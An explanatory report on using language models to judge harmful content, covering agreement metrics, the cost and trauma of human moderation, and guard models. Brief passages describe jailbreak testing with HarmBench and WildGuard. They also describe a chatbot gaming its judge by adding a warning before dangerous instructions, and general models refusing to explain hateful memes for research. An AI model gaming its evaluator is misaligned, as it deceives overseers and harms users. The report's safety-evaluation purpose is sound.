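# Language models as judges of content safety, and whether they can simulate how people perceive harm

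## What is a harm judgement, and how is agreement between judges measured?

A harm judgement is a label or score that records whether a piece of content is harmful, or how harmful it is. Social media companies use these judgements to decide which posts to take down. Companies that build chatbots use them to decide which requests a chatbot should refuse, and to check its answers to the rest. Researchers call the people who make these judgements raters or annotators. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now often does this work instead, and is then acting as a model judge. Some researchers also have models answer as a particular person or group would. Whether a model can do these tasks well depends on what it has to reproduce and how researchers measure agreement.

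Some content is hard to judge, such as a Facebook post from the summer of 2025. Its author, writing in Ukrainian, blamed Ukraine's politicians for catastrophic mistakes in the response to the Russian offensive and told them "you will be judged and beaten harshly". Meta, which owns Facebook, removed the post as a threat of violence. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, then raised the case with the company. According to the Board's *Rhetorical Threats Against Authorities* (2026), this led Meta to decide that the sentence was criticism of the country's leaders and restore the post. Meta made both decisions under the same policy, which bans threats that could lead to death or serious injury, including veiled ones. The company also says it tries to distinguish casual or awareness-raising statements from credible threats.

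Conversations with chatbots also include borderline cases. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the United States rated 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). Their ratings varied widely for a request to name the tools or objects that academic papers on self-harm document most often. A nurse might ask that question, and so might someone planning to hurt themselves. The chatbot's answer is hard to judge for the same reason, since a bare list of objects could inform the nurse and endanger the other person.

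### Four things a judge might reproduce

A company may want a model to give the self-harm question the label that its written policy requires. In that case there is, at least in principle, a right answer that doesn't depend on how anyone feels about the question.

It may instead want to know how a particular group, such as parents or young adults, would rate the question. The target is then the group's average rating or, better, the full distribution of its ratings, because an average of 50 could mean that everybody was mildly uneasy, or that half the group saw nothing wrong and the other half was appalled.

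A third possible target is the rating that one particular person would give. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that scored predictions of a group's ratings separately from predictions of each member's. The data concerned sarcasm, irony and similar matters, but the same distinction applies to harm. In one example, four people rated how sarcastic a reply was on a six-point scale and gave it 1, 3, 1 and 2. For the group task, a system had to predict that half the ratings were 1, a quarter were 2 and a quarter were 3. For the individual task, it had to predict each person's rating. A system could get the proportions right and still attribute every rating above 1 to the wrong person. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction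 between strong perspectivism, in which researchers keep each rater's label separate from training through to evaluation, and weak perspectivism, in which they eventually merge the labels into one group opinion.

The last target is the experience that led to a rating. Suppose two raters both give the self-harm question an 80, one while remembering a sibling's stay in hospital and the other from a general sense that chatbots should avoid the subject. A model that outputs 80 matches both equally well. Ratings do reflect experience to some extent. Li and colleagues found that people who reported more exposure to online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, one of several systematic differences between raters. But every measure of agreement in common use compares labels or scores, so even a perfect result would not show whether the model had captured anything of what the rater went through.

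### Applying a rulebook or giving one's own view

A rater's label depends a good deal on the question asked. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of annotation in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply a rulebook and set their opinions aside, while in descriptive annotation they give their own views, and the labels amount to a very detailed survey of those views.

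Röttger and colleagues illustrated the difference with an experiment. Sixty raters based in the UK, in three groups of 20, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The own-view group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The rulebook group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and had detailed guidelines to consult. A control group got the rulebook question with only a short definition of hate speech. Average agreement was 73.9% in the own-view group, 93.7% in the rulebook group and 72.5% in the control group. The gap looks much larger on kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The kappa values were 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15 respectively. Agreement rose only when raters had the detailed guidelines, and the control group seem to have fallen back on their own views. The researchers had picked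 posts on which three earlier raters had split two to one, so raters would probably disagree less over an ordinary sample. But all three groups saw the same posts, so this selection doesn't explain the differences between them.

A low kappa therefore means different things in the two settings. When raters apply a rulebook, it is a sign that somebody misapplied the rules or that the rules are inadequate, and the researchers should fix the problem. When raters give their own views, it may reflect honest differences of belief or carelessness, and researchers cannot tell which from kappa alone. Röttger and colleagues conclude that agreement among own-view raters can at best measure how subjective a task is, not how good the data are.

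Agreement with rulebook labels shows that a model judge can apply the policy, but it is not evidence about what any group of people finds harmful. A model that matches people's own views may be useless for enforcing a policy. Two of the 11 collections of hateful or abusive text that Röttger and colleagues reviewed did not clearly fit either approach, so matching their labels does not settle which of the two a model can do. Applying a rulebook also still takes some personal judgement, because no set of guidelines covers every case, as Meta's two readings of the Ukrainian post show.

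### Language models, prompts and training

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a large language model as an AI model trained on large amounts of text to perform language tasks such as generating, translating or summarising. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, whenever a prediction is wrong. The resulting base model is good at continuing a text but unreliable at following instructions. If it is given a question, it may well continue with more questions.

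Fine-tuning is further training on additional data, which adapts a model to a specific task or makes it more useful in general. To build a model judge, a developer might fine-tune a model on several thousand posts and the ratings people gave them. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on examples that include a description of the task in ordinary language, along with the input and the desired output (*Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models*, 2023). It turns a base model, which predicts text, into one that does what a user asks.

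A prompt is the input given to a model. For a model judge, it usually contains the content to be judged, a question about it and a list of permitted answers. It can also include a written policy, a few examples with past ratings, or a persona, which is an instruction to answer as a certain kind of person. Unlike fine-tuning, changing the prompt does not change the model's weights, so the same model can judge strictly in one request and leniently in the next.

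The difference between base and instruction-tuned models matters when the target is a spread of ratings. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) measured the probability that 23 openly available models, including versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, assigned to each point of a five-point scale. The base models distributed their probability almost evenly, while the instruction-tuned models put most of it on one or two points.

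### Agreement on labels

When judges sort content into categories such as safe and unsafe, the simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items to which both give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it can easily mislead when harmful content is rare. If two judges label the same 100 items, and each marks 10 as unsafe with 5 of those in common, their percent agreement is 90%, even though each judge marked as safe half of the items the other marked as unsafe.

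| | Judge B: unsafe | Judge B: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge A: unsafe** | 5 | 5 |
| **Judge A: safe** | 5 | 85 |

The two judges agree on 5 + 85 = 90 items, or 90%. But when either judge labels an item harmful, the other does so only half the time.

Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. If both judges scattered their labels at random but kept to their rates of 10% unsafe and 90% safe, they would both say "unsafe" on 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of items and both say "safe" on 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%. Chance agreement is thus 82%. The formula is

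kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which here gives (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. Beyond chance there were 18 points of agreement to be had, and the judges got 8 of them.

Kappa depends heavily on how common the unsafe label is. If each judge had marked 50 items unsafe, 45 of them the same, they would again agree on 90 items, but chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.80. Kappas are therefore hard to compare between datasets with very different shares of harmful content. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), for instance, six people checked a model judge's labels for chatbot responses against a written rubric. Person and model agreed 86.7% of the time, less often than the two judges in the table, yet kappa was 0.71, which implies chance agreement of about 54%. It is more useful to compare these figures with agreement among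 the six people, who agreed with one another 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76.

Researchers often describe kappa values in words, such as "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80. These labels go back to Landis and Koch in 1977, who offered no evidence for the cut-offs. A single kappa can also hide large differences between criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports a test in which three models (Gemini, Qwen and Kimi) voted on whether chatbot answers to users showing signs of psychosis met fixed criteria. Kappa between the majority vote and the human consensus was 0.74 overall, but ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 across criteria.

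Several statistics related to kappa also separate real agreement from chance agreement. Scott's pi estimates chance agreement slightly differently, Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters (the hate speech experiment used it), and Krippendorff's alpha also copes with missing ratings. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) shows how much correcting for chance can matter. In that study, 2024-era models marked answers to trivia questions. Llama-3 8B, a small model, agreed with people on well over 80% of answers, but its Scott's pi was only 0.59.

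F1 measures how well one set of labels matches another that is taken as correct. If we take judge A's labels as correct, precision for the unsafe category is the share of B's unsafe labels that are right, 5 out of 10. Recall is the share of the items A labelled unsafe that B also labelled unsafe, again 5 out of 10. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.50. The same calculation for the safe category gives 0.94. Macro-averaged F1 is the average over the categories, 0.72, so the rare category counts as much as the common one. A judge that labels everything safe would score 90% on percent agreement with A, but its macro-averaged F1 would be about 0.47 and its kappa exactly 0.

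### Agreement on scores

Ratings on a scale need other measures, because a small disagreement should count less than a large one. Correlation shows whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 (perfectly opposed) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (perfectly in step). *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of model judges in medicine, lists it with agreement rate and kappa as one of three widely reported measures. But correlation doesn't really measure agreement. If a person rates four posts 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a model rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though they gave no post the same rating. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes a model that consistently scores answers 0.3 points below people, and so has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45. Such a model may still be fine for ranking, but it would be a poor choice for deciding whether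 a given post crosses a fixed line. In the trivia test by Thakur and colleagues, for example, Mistral 7B had a Scott's pi of just 0.66 but ranked nine competing models in almost the same order as the human markers did.

Mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, ignoring their direction. Mean squared error squares each error before averaging, so large errors count for far more. If a model is one point off on each of four posts, its mean absolute error and mean squared error are both 1. If it is exactly right on three posts but four points off on the fourth, its mean absolute error is still 1, but its mean squared error is 4. Li and colleagues chose mean absolute error for their harm ratings, partly so that confident predictions would not weigh too heavily. As an example of a bad score, random guessing on their data was off by about 39 points out of 100.

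None of these measures captures the spread of opinion within a group. For that, researchers use the earth mover's distance (or Wasserstein distance), which compares two distributions of ratings. If each distribution is the same amount of earth piled along the rating scale, the distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it moves. In a small example that Occhipinti and colleagues take from real data, four men and four women rated the offensiveness of a profane Reddit comment about laws on what women may do with their bodies.

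| Rating | 1 (not offensive) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (very offensive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Men** | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Women** | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both groups average 2.5 (or 0.375 if the scale runs from 0 to 1), so a comparison of averages would find no difference. In order, the men's ratings are 2, 2, 3, 3 and the women's are 1, 1, 3, 5. To turn the men's ratings into the women's, two ratings move one step each, one stays where it is and one moves two steps. The total of four steps, divided by four raters, gives a distance of 1.0. The general method compares the percentage of each group's ratings at or below each point of the scale, and adds up the gaps. For the men and women respectively, the percentages are 0% and 50% at the first point, 50% and 50% at the second, 100% and 75% at the third, and 100% and 75% at the fourth. The gaps are 0.5, 0, 0.25 and 0.25, which also add up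 to 1.0.

The largest possible distance on a five-point scale is 4, which occurs when everyone in one group picks one end and everyone in the other group picks the opposite end. Occhipinti and colleagues divide the measured distance by 4 and subtract the result from 1, which gives a similarity score between 0 and 1. The score for the men and women is 1 − 1.0/4 = 0.75.

That score is less impressive than it sounds. A judge that never read the comment and put 20% on every point of the scale would score 0.775 against the men and 0.85 against the women. It would do better against the women only because their ratings are more scattered. Occhipinti and colleagues knew that the measure favours spread-out predictions, so they repeated their comparisons with a cruder test, which checks whether the model's most likely rating was also the group's most common one. In small groups, a single rating can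 also change the result a lot. If the one woman who chose 5 had chosen 3, the distance between the groups would have been half as large.

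## Why is human annotation of harmful content expensive?

Researchers who want to know what a group thinks have to buy many labels, because ratings from one person, or from four, are weak evidence of the group's views. Each label costs 12.5 cents if a rater earns $15 an hour and spends 30 seconds on each item. Researchers also have to find suitable raters and check their work, and the material can damage the health of the people who read or watch it.

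### How many raters an item needs

Suppose 30% of a group would find a certain post harmful, and researchers ask a random sample of *n* members. The standard error, which is roughly how far the sample's figure will typically fall from the true one, is

standard error = √(0.3 × 0.7 / *n*)

Suppose 30% of people would find a post harmful. With 5 randomly chosen raters, the standard error of the estimated share is about 20 percentage points, and about one panel in six would contain nobody who found the post harmful. With 50 raters, the standard error falls to 6.5 percentage points, and most samples would give a figure between 17% and 43%. Halving the error takes four times as many raters, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of raters.

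Most annotation projects use only three to five raters per item (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). Three to five may be enough to catch mistakes in labels that follow a rulebook, but that is far too few to estimate how opinion divides within one group, let alone several.

Consider an illustrative project in which members of 10 groups each rate 1,000 items, at 30 seconds a label and $15 an hour.

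| Raters per group | Standard error (if 30% find an item harmful) | Labels | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 50,000 | $6,250 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 100,000 | $12,500 |
| 50 | 0.065 | 500,000 | $62,500 |
| 200 | 0.03 | 2,000,000 | $250,000 |

With 50 raters per group, the project needs 500 people, each working for a little over eight hours. Even then, the sample may be too small to distinguish some groups on a single item. If 30% of one group and 45% of another found a post harmful, the standard error of the difference would be nearly 10 points, so the 15-point gap could easily be due to chance.

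Researchers can save money if they only want to know a group's average strictness across all 1,000 items, because much of the error on individual items cancels out. But differences between raters don't cancel in the same way. If the same five people rate everything and two happen to be unusually strict, their strictness affects the whole dataset.

### Published budgets and pay

Li and colleagues recruited their 100 raters through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and collected 15,000 ratings. At 12.5 cents each, these would cost $1,875. A hundred ratings per request describe the sample as a whole well, but a group that made up a tenth of it would have only ten raters.

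Social media companies spend far more on content review. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (Gonzalez and Matias, 2025) cites reports that companies pay up to $500 million a year to a single contractor, and an estimate by journalists that the industry was worth $8 billion in 2024. These sums cover day-to-day moderation as well as training data, so they can't be converted into a price per label. The same review reports that moderators on one platform get 15 seconds per video and those on another have to process a report every 55 seconds, which suggests that 30 seconds is a reasonable assumption.

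Wages vary widely. *Queering the Audits* (2026), a study in which workshop participants examined AI systems for harms to queer people, cites reporting from 2023 that annotation workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour. At that rate, wages for the illustrative project would fall from $62,500 to under $8,400. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports that 58% of the 19 moderators it surveyed in the Seattle area earned $90,000 a year or more. For a full-time worker, $90,000 a year is about $45 an hour, which would raise the project's wages to $187,500. In the same study, 79% of a larger group of moderators, recruited through contractors in countries such as India and the Philippines, earned $30,000 a year or less.

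A company can take advantage of these differences when it wants labels that follow a rulebook, because it can train people almost anywhere to apply a policy. But if it wants the views of a particular group, it has to ask members of that group. For example, cheaper labels from Nairobi can't replace the opinions of retired people in Ohio.

Low pay has also led to disputes outside content moderation. In May 2025, a former employee of the data-labelling company Scale AI sued it for alleged wage theft, according to Gazetteer SF, a San Francisco news site. Some moderation work is unpaid and so appears in no budget. Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, points out that millions of volunteers moderate communities on sites such as Reddit, and that their work contributes to the profits of commercial platforms.

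### Finding raters and keeping labels usable

The $62,500 covers only the time that raters spend labelling. If a group makes up 1% of the people on a recruitment site, researchers have to screen about 5,000 people to find 50 members. At a minute each, screening adds $1,250 for that one group, assuming the site has enough members. Researchers who skip this step risk harming the group as well as leaving a gap in their data. Participants in *Queering the Audits* noted that when raters wrongly label queer content as toxic, moderation systems learn to remove it, and queer users lose places to meet.

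Hiring specialists is relatively inexpensive if a few opinions are enough. At $100 an hour, one specialist could label all 1,000 items for about $830 if they also took 30 seconds per item. Difficult medical or legal questions take longer, and a panel of 50 specialists would be hard to recruit whatever the pay.

Language can be a bigger problem for companies that moderate content from many countries. Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Beyond Content Exposure* that when Facebook hired the outsourcing company Sama in 2019 to moderate content from sub-Saharan Africa, Sama recruited people across the region and moved them to Kenya. Each worker needed a work permit as well as a salary.

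Some raters produce unusable work. Aroyo and colleagues discarded the work of 19 of their 123 raters, some for working suspiciously fast and some for giving every conversation the same label. At that rate, the illustrative project would have to pay about 590 people to get 500 usable raters, raising wages to nearly $74,000. Training each person for an hour would add almost $9,000. Rulebook labels need this training most, because raters have to learn the guidelines before they start.

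Rulebook labels also go out of date. If a company changes its rule on veiled threats, somebody has to rewrite the guidelines, retrain the raters and recheck every post the change might affect. Descriptive labels still apply after a policy change, although people's views also shift. Labels for a chatbot's answers become much less useful when a new version answers differently. This is one reason Li and colleagues asked people to rate requests instead of answers, so that the same ratings can be used to test any model.

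### Psychological injury

In Gauthier and colleagues' international sample of 166 moderators, 68% had reviewed content about terrorism and 66% had reviewed physical or sexual abuse of children. On average, they spent three hours a day on potentially distressing material and reported about 13 unwanted memories of it in the previous two weeks.

Viewing harmful content can cause post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), whose symptoms include intrusive memories, avoidance of reminders and constant alertness. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual normally excludes exposure through television, films or pictures but makes an exception for exposure at work, so a moderator who has only seen videos can still qualify for the diagnosis.

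Estimates of how many moderators have such conditions depend heavily on the method. Gonzalez and Matias distinguish clinical measures, which help clinicians diagnose individuals and which courts and insurers may rely on, from research measures, which help compare jobs or workplaces. Most studies of moderators use short questionnaires. A score above a cut-off means someone probably has a condition or is in considerable distress, but it isn't a diagnosis.

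Gauthier and colleagues used both questionnaires and interviews to assess their 19 US moderators, and the questionnaires gave much higher rates. On the questionnaires, 5 of the 19 scored above the cut-off for PTSD and 8 above the one for depression. Trained interviewers, working under clinical supervision, found current PTSD in one person and a current mood disorder in three. Questionnaire rates were similar in the international sample, at 26% for PTSD and 49% for depression, but nobody interviewed those workers, so the true rates could be much lower.

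The US study also had a comparison group of 26 data labellers and technical support workers, who didn't expect to see disturbing content. None of them had current PTSD or a current mood disorder. The researchers conclude that moderators were eight times as likely to have a mood disorder, but they base this on three cases among the moderators and none in the comparison group, and the difference had disappeared three months later. A history of major depression was more common among the moderators (58% compared with 27%). Since the researchers hadn't assessed anyone before the job began, some of that depression may well have predated it.

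Abdelkadir and colleagues found more distress among moderators in Africa. They surveyed 134 current and former moderators, mostly for TikTok and Meta, with a ten-question measure of distress over the past week. 55% scored above 20, which indicates moderate-to-severe or severe distress. The average score was 21.9, compared with 9.9 in the general population and 10.7 in an earlier survey of 160 moderators, mainly outside Africa.

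Some of that gap probably comes from who answered. The researchers recruited through online groups of moderators, where people with grievances may be easier to find, and 62% of their respondents had already left the job. The earlier survey drew on a company's pool of moderators. A fairer comparison would use only current moderators, and the 44 at TikTok averaged 17.2, still well above 10.7. In the researchers' sample, 78% of Meta moderators were in moderate-to-severe or severe distress, against 47% at TikTok. But all of the Meta moderators had left, and after adjusting for this and other differences between the workers, the researchers found no significant difference between the companies.

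Abdelkadir and colleagues cite a December 2024 Guardian report that more than 140 Facebook moderators in Kenya had been diagnosed with severe PTSD. The diagnoses were part of a lawsuit against Meta and Sama. These clinical diagnoses are stronger evidence of injury to those individuals than a questionnaire would be, but people who join a lawsuit over their health are more likely than their colleagues to be ill, so the figure can't be used to estimate how common PTSD is among moderators in general.

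All of this evidence concerns people who do the work for a living. Someone who rates short texts on a research site for a total of eight hours probably faces a much smaller risk, though text can still be disturbing. Sama's workers in Kenya also labelled written descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI, to help make ChatGPT safer.

### Who pays for the injuries

In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. That is about a tenth of what a company may pay one contracting firm in a year.

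In Kenya, former moderators have been in court with Meta and Sama since 2022 over low wages and poor mental health support. According to Ngugi (2026) in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, a central question is whether Meta can avoid responsibility because it never formally employed them. The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation that works on technology in Africa, argues that outsourcing leaves injured workers pursuing a contractor while the company that benefits avoids accountability. In *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, Muthoni describes a separate claim in which 30 people are seeking 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, or 120 million each.

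The contractor may not be there to pay. Sama had stopped moderating content for Meta but still labelled its data until 2026. WHIO, a US broadcaster, reported that Meta then ended that contract too and Sama gave notice of 1,108 layoffs. By November, Sama was winding down and selling its assets, and Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reported that the company blamed the litigation. After the Kenyan lawsuits, Meta had moved its African moderation to Ghana, where the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) found even worse conditions.

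Moderators in Spain have also disputed their pay. Telus, a Canadian contractor, laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025 when its contract with Meta ended. More than half of them had already started legal action over alleged pay discrimination based on language and origin, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). A union is now asking a court to cancel the layoffs, which it calls retaliation.

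### What protects workers, and how much conditions matter

If low pay and bad management cause much of the harm, employers could reduce it without replacing anyone with a model. The African interviews give this objection considerable support. Abdelkadir and colleagues spoke to 15 moderators, some of whom thought they were applying for jobs in translation or customer service. Many had moved abroad for the work and were stuck there when their permits expired. They worked to strict quotas, and confidentiality agreements stopped them from talking to friends or family about what they had seen.

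The survey results suggest that both the content moderators see and their circumstances affect their distress. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers found that moderators exposed to distressing content several times a day scored about 5.4 points higher on distress than those rarely exposed. Among former moderators, those out of work scored 4.1 points higher than those with work. The 5.4-point difference may be too low because the researchers adjusted for drug or medication use, which can itself result from distress.

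Other studies disagree about exposure. The online survey *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* found that people who saw distressing content more often were more distressed. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link with hours per day, but most of their moderators spent about four hours or less on such material, so there was little variation in which to detect one. They found more depression among people who thought wellbeing was less of a priority at their workplace. Good pay evidently does not fully protect moderators, since those in the US had more mood disorders at first than a comparison group with similar incomes, but three cases are too few to settle much.

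There is less evidence on what helps. In *Content moderator coping strategies*, another survey, moderators who sought support from colleagues had lower distress, while wellbeing services made no measurable difference. That may be because the people who use the services are the most distressed, or because the services are poor. All 15 African interviewees found their services unhelpful, and many feared that counsellors passed on what they heard to managers. One moderator calculated that two therapists could see at most 42 people a day, when a shift had more than 200. The moderators wanted independent therapists trained in trauma.

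Most of these remedies would make human labels more expensive. An employer who limits disturbing material to three hours of an eight-hour day needs nearly three times as many people to review the same amount in the same time, although they can do other work in the remaining hours. Hiding part of an image can make labels less accurate. A former TikTok moderator said that when the disturbing parts are greyed out, "you're going to miss a violation", and accuracy scores fall.

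Several of the moderators wanted software to handle the worst material for them, or at least to sort it by type so they would know what they were about to see. They did not expect it to do the whole job.

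## How does a language model judge content, and what is the case for using one?

The kind of software those moderators wanted already exists. A language model given a written policy and a post can label the post within seconds, for far less than a person's wage. The quality of the label depends partly on the model and partly on choices the company makes before and after the model runs.

### One post, from policy to verdict

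Meta removed and later restored a Ukrainian post whose author told politicians they would be "judged and beaten harshly". To have a language model judge this post, a company would write a prompt that starts with its policy on violent threats, followed by the post and any context it wants to add, such as the author's earlier posts. The prompt would end with an instruction to reply with only "unsafe" or "safe".

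The model splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. Suppose that "unsafe" gets a score of 2.0 and "safe" gets 1.2 (both numbers are invented). To convert scores into probabilities, the software raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides by the total. Ignoring all other tokens, this gives

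P(unsafe) = e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.2) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 3.32) ≈ 0.69

The company then compares 0.69 with a threshold. With the same model, it would remove the post if the threshold were 0.5 and leave it up if the threshold were 0.8.

Where to put the threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If *p* is the probability that the post breaks the policy, removing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a wrongful removal, and leaving it up has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a missed threat. Removal is therefore the better choice when

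*p* > cost of wrongful removal / (cost of wrongful removal + cost of missed threat)

A company that considers a wrongful removal four times as bad as a missed threat should set the threshold for removal at 0.8. If it considers a missed threat four times as bad, the threshold should be 0.2. It can also set two thresholds and send content that scores between them to a person.

This reasoning assumes that the probabilities are accurate, so that about 69% of the posts scored 0.69 break the policy, but they are often inaccurate. The instruction-tuned models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested put most of their probability on one or two answers, and a judge that behaves like this will score many borderline posts close to 0 or 1. The company can check the scores against a sample of posts that people have labelled and adjust the threshold accordingly. If a model is available only through a service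 that doesn't reveal probabilities, the company can ask it the same question ten times, with some randomness in the answers, and count how often it answers "unsafe".

Changing the threshold cannot make up for missing context. If the prompt contains only the one sentence about beating, the model has no information about the military failures the author was complaining about.

### Three ways to build a judge

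The simplest design is a general-purpose model with a prompt like the one above. It needs no training, and the company can rewrite the policy at any time. But developers train general models to avoid offensive language, which can make them worse at explaining why content is harmful. Meguellati, Zeghina and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Semantic Augmentation for Harmful Content Detection*, worked with Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. When they asked for explanations of hateful memes, they often got a refusal or a paraphrase that left out the words that made the meme hateful. They had to tell the models explicitly to preserve offensive expressions.

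A guard model is a model judge trained specifically to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an influential early example, made by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B, a small general model, on about 14,000 prompts and responses that Meta's own testers had labelled. The resulting model takes a list of harm categories, such as violence and hate or suicide and self-harm, followed by the conversation to judge. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe content, the categories that apply. The score is the probability that the first word of the output is "unsafe".

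The researchers wanted Llama Guard to follow any list of categories it was given, so that other companies could adapt it. During training, they sometimes deleted the category that an example violated and changed the correct answer to "safe". This gave the model some flexibility, but what it classified as violence still depended largely on the training examples. A company with very different rules would probably need to fine-tune it again.

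Han, Rao and colleagues (2024) trained *WildGuard* on a much larger collection of nearly 87,000 examples. It judges separately whether a request is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the chatbot refused. The refusal judgment helps developers find chatbots that refuse harmless requests. GPT-4 supplied most of the training labels, so WildGuard may well have learned some of GPT-4's mistakes.

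More recent guard models cover more kinds of content. Llama Guard 4, which Meta released in 2025, can judge images as well as text. Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba released the same year, covers 119 languages and dialects. It also has a "controversial" label, between safe and unsafe, for content whose safety depends on whose standards apply. A company can treat such content as safe on a service for adults and unsafe on one for children.

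The third design is a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before answering and takes its policy from the prompt each time. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two openly available models of this kind. For the Ukrainian post, such a model might write that "judged" suggests a court, that the post names no time or place for a beating, and that the rest criticizes the leadership, and then conclude that the policy allows the post. A human reviewer can read this and spot a misreading of the policy, though the written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced the verdict.

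The extra text makes reasoning models slower and more expensive to run. OpenAI also acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than a reasoning model on complex risks. In its own products, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and uses the reasoning model only on content they pick out. NVIDIA's Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning, a smaller model that also takes a custom policy, has a mode that skips the reasoning when speed matters more.

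### Scoring safety tests and training other models

Chatbot developers use model judges for more than moderation, most directly as filters. A guard model checks each request before the chatbot answers it and each answer before the user sees it. Han and colleagues found that using WildGuard this way cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training) from 79.8% to 2.4%.

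Model judges also score safety tests. For *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) described 510 harmful behaviours and tried to get chatbots to carry them out. A fine-tuned Llama 2 model then judged whether each response carried out the behaviour. The attack success rate is the share of responses that did. Tests like this produce far too many responses for people to read every time a developer changes a model.

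Small errors by the judge can badly distort such a score when unsafe responses are rare. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 responses, of which 50 are unsafe. A judge that catches 90% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones will report about 45 + 48 = 93, nearly double the true number. If the developer then fixes the chatbot so that only 10 responses are unsafe, the same judge will report about 9 + 50 = 59, a drop of just over a third when the true drop is 80%.

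The same judgements can also train a chatbot. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave a model two responses to the same request, along with a written principle, and asked which was less harmful. The probabilities it assigned became training data for a second model, which scored a chatbot's responses during training. The first model supplied the labels for harmlessness, though people still supplied those for helpfulness. The judge's mistakes matter more in training than in testing, because the chatbot learns to produce whatever scores well. If the judge gives too much credit for a polite warning at the start of an answer, the chatbot may learn to add the warning and then give the dangerous instructions.

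### Price and speed

The usual case for model judges begins with price. Suppose a policy and a post together come to 1,200 tokens and a model costs 50 cents per million tokens. One judgement then costs 0.06 cents, and a million cost $600. If the model also writes 500 tokens of reasoning about each post, at $2 per million tokens, the total rises to $1,600. A million human labels would cost $125,000 at the rate assumed earlier, 12.5 cents each.

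Published comparisons show similar gaps in cost, although not all of them concern harm. Meguellati and colleagues paid crowdworkers about $1,100 to caption and explain 2,000 memes, or 55 cents a meme. The equivalent work on 9,500 memes cost $3 with Llama 3.1, $3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $30 with GPT-4o. Per meme, people cost about 170 times as much as GPT-4o and about 1,700 times as much as the other two models.

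The captions and explanations were extra material for training a separate classifier, not harm labels, and the crowdworkers were told not to name the persuasion techniques that the classifier would have to detect. The models' task was also easier because they cleaned up captions that other software had already written. On the other hand, the $1,100 seems to leave out what the researchers spent on the 230 of their 300 recruits whose work they rejected, since it is almost exactly what three minutes per meme costs at the study's rate of $11 an hour.

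*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compares the cost and accuracy of models and professional reviewers on a task much closer to content moderation. Both judged 1,500 videos for brand safety, meaning whether a company would want its advertisements to appear beside them. The topics included drugs, violence and children's content. The reviewers achieved an F1 of 0.98 and cost $974. The best models, from Google's Gemini family, reached 0.91, and one of them cost $28.

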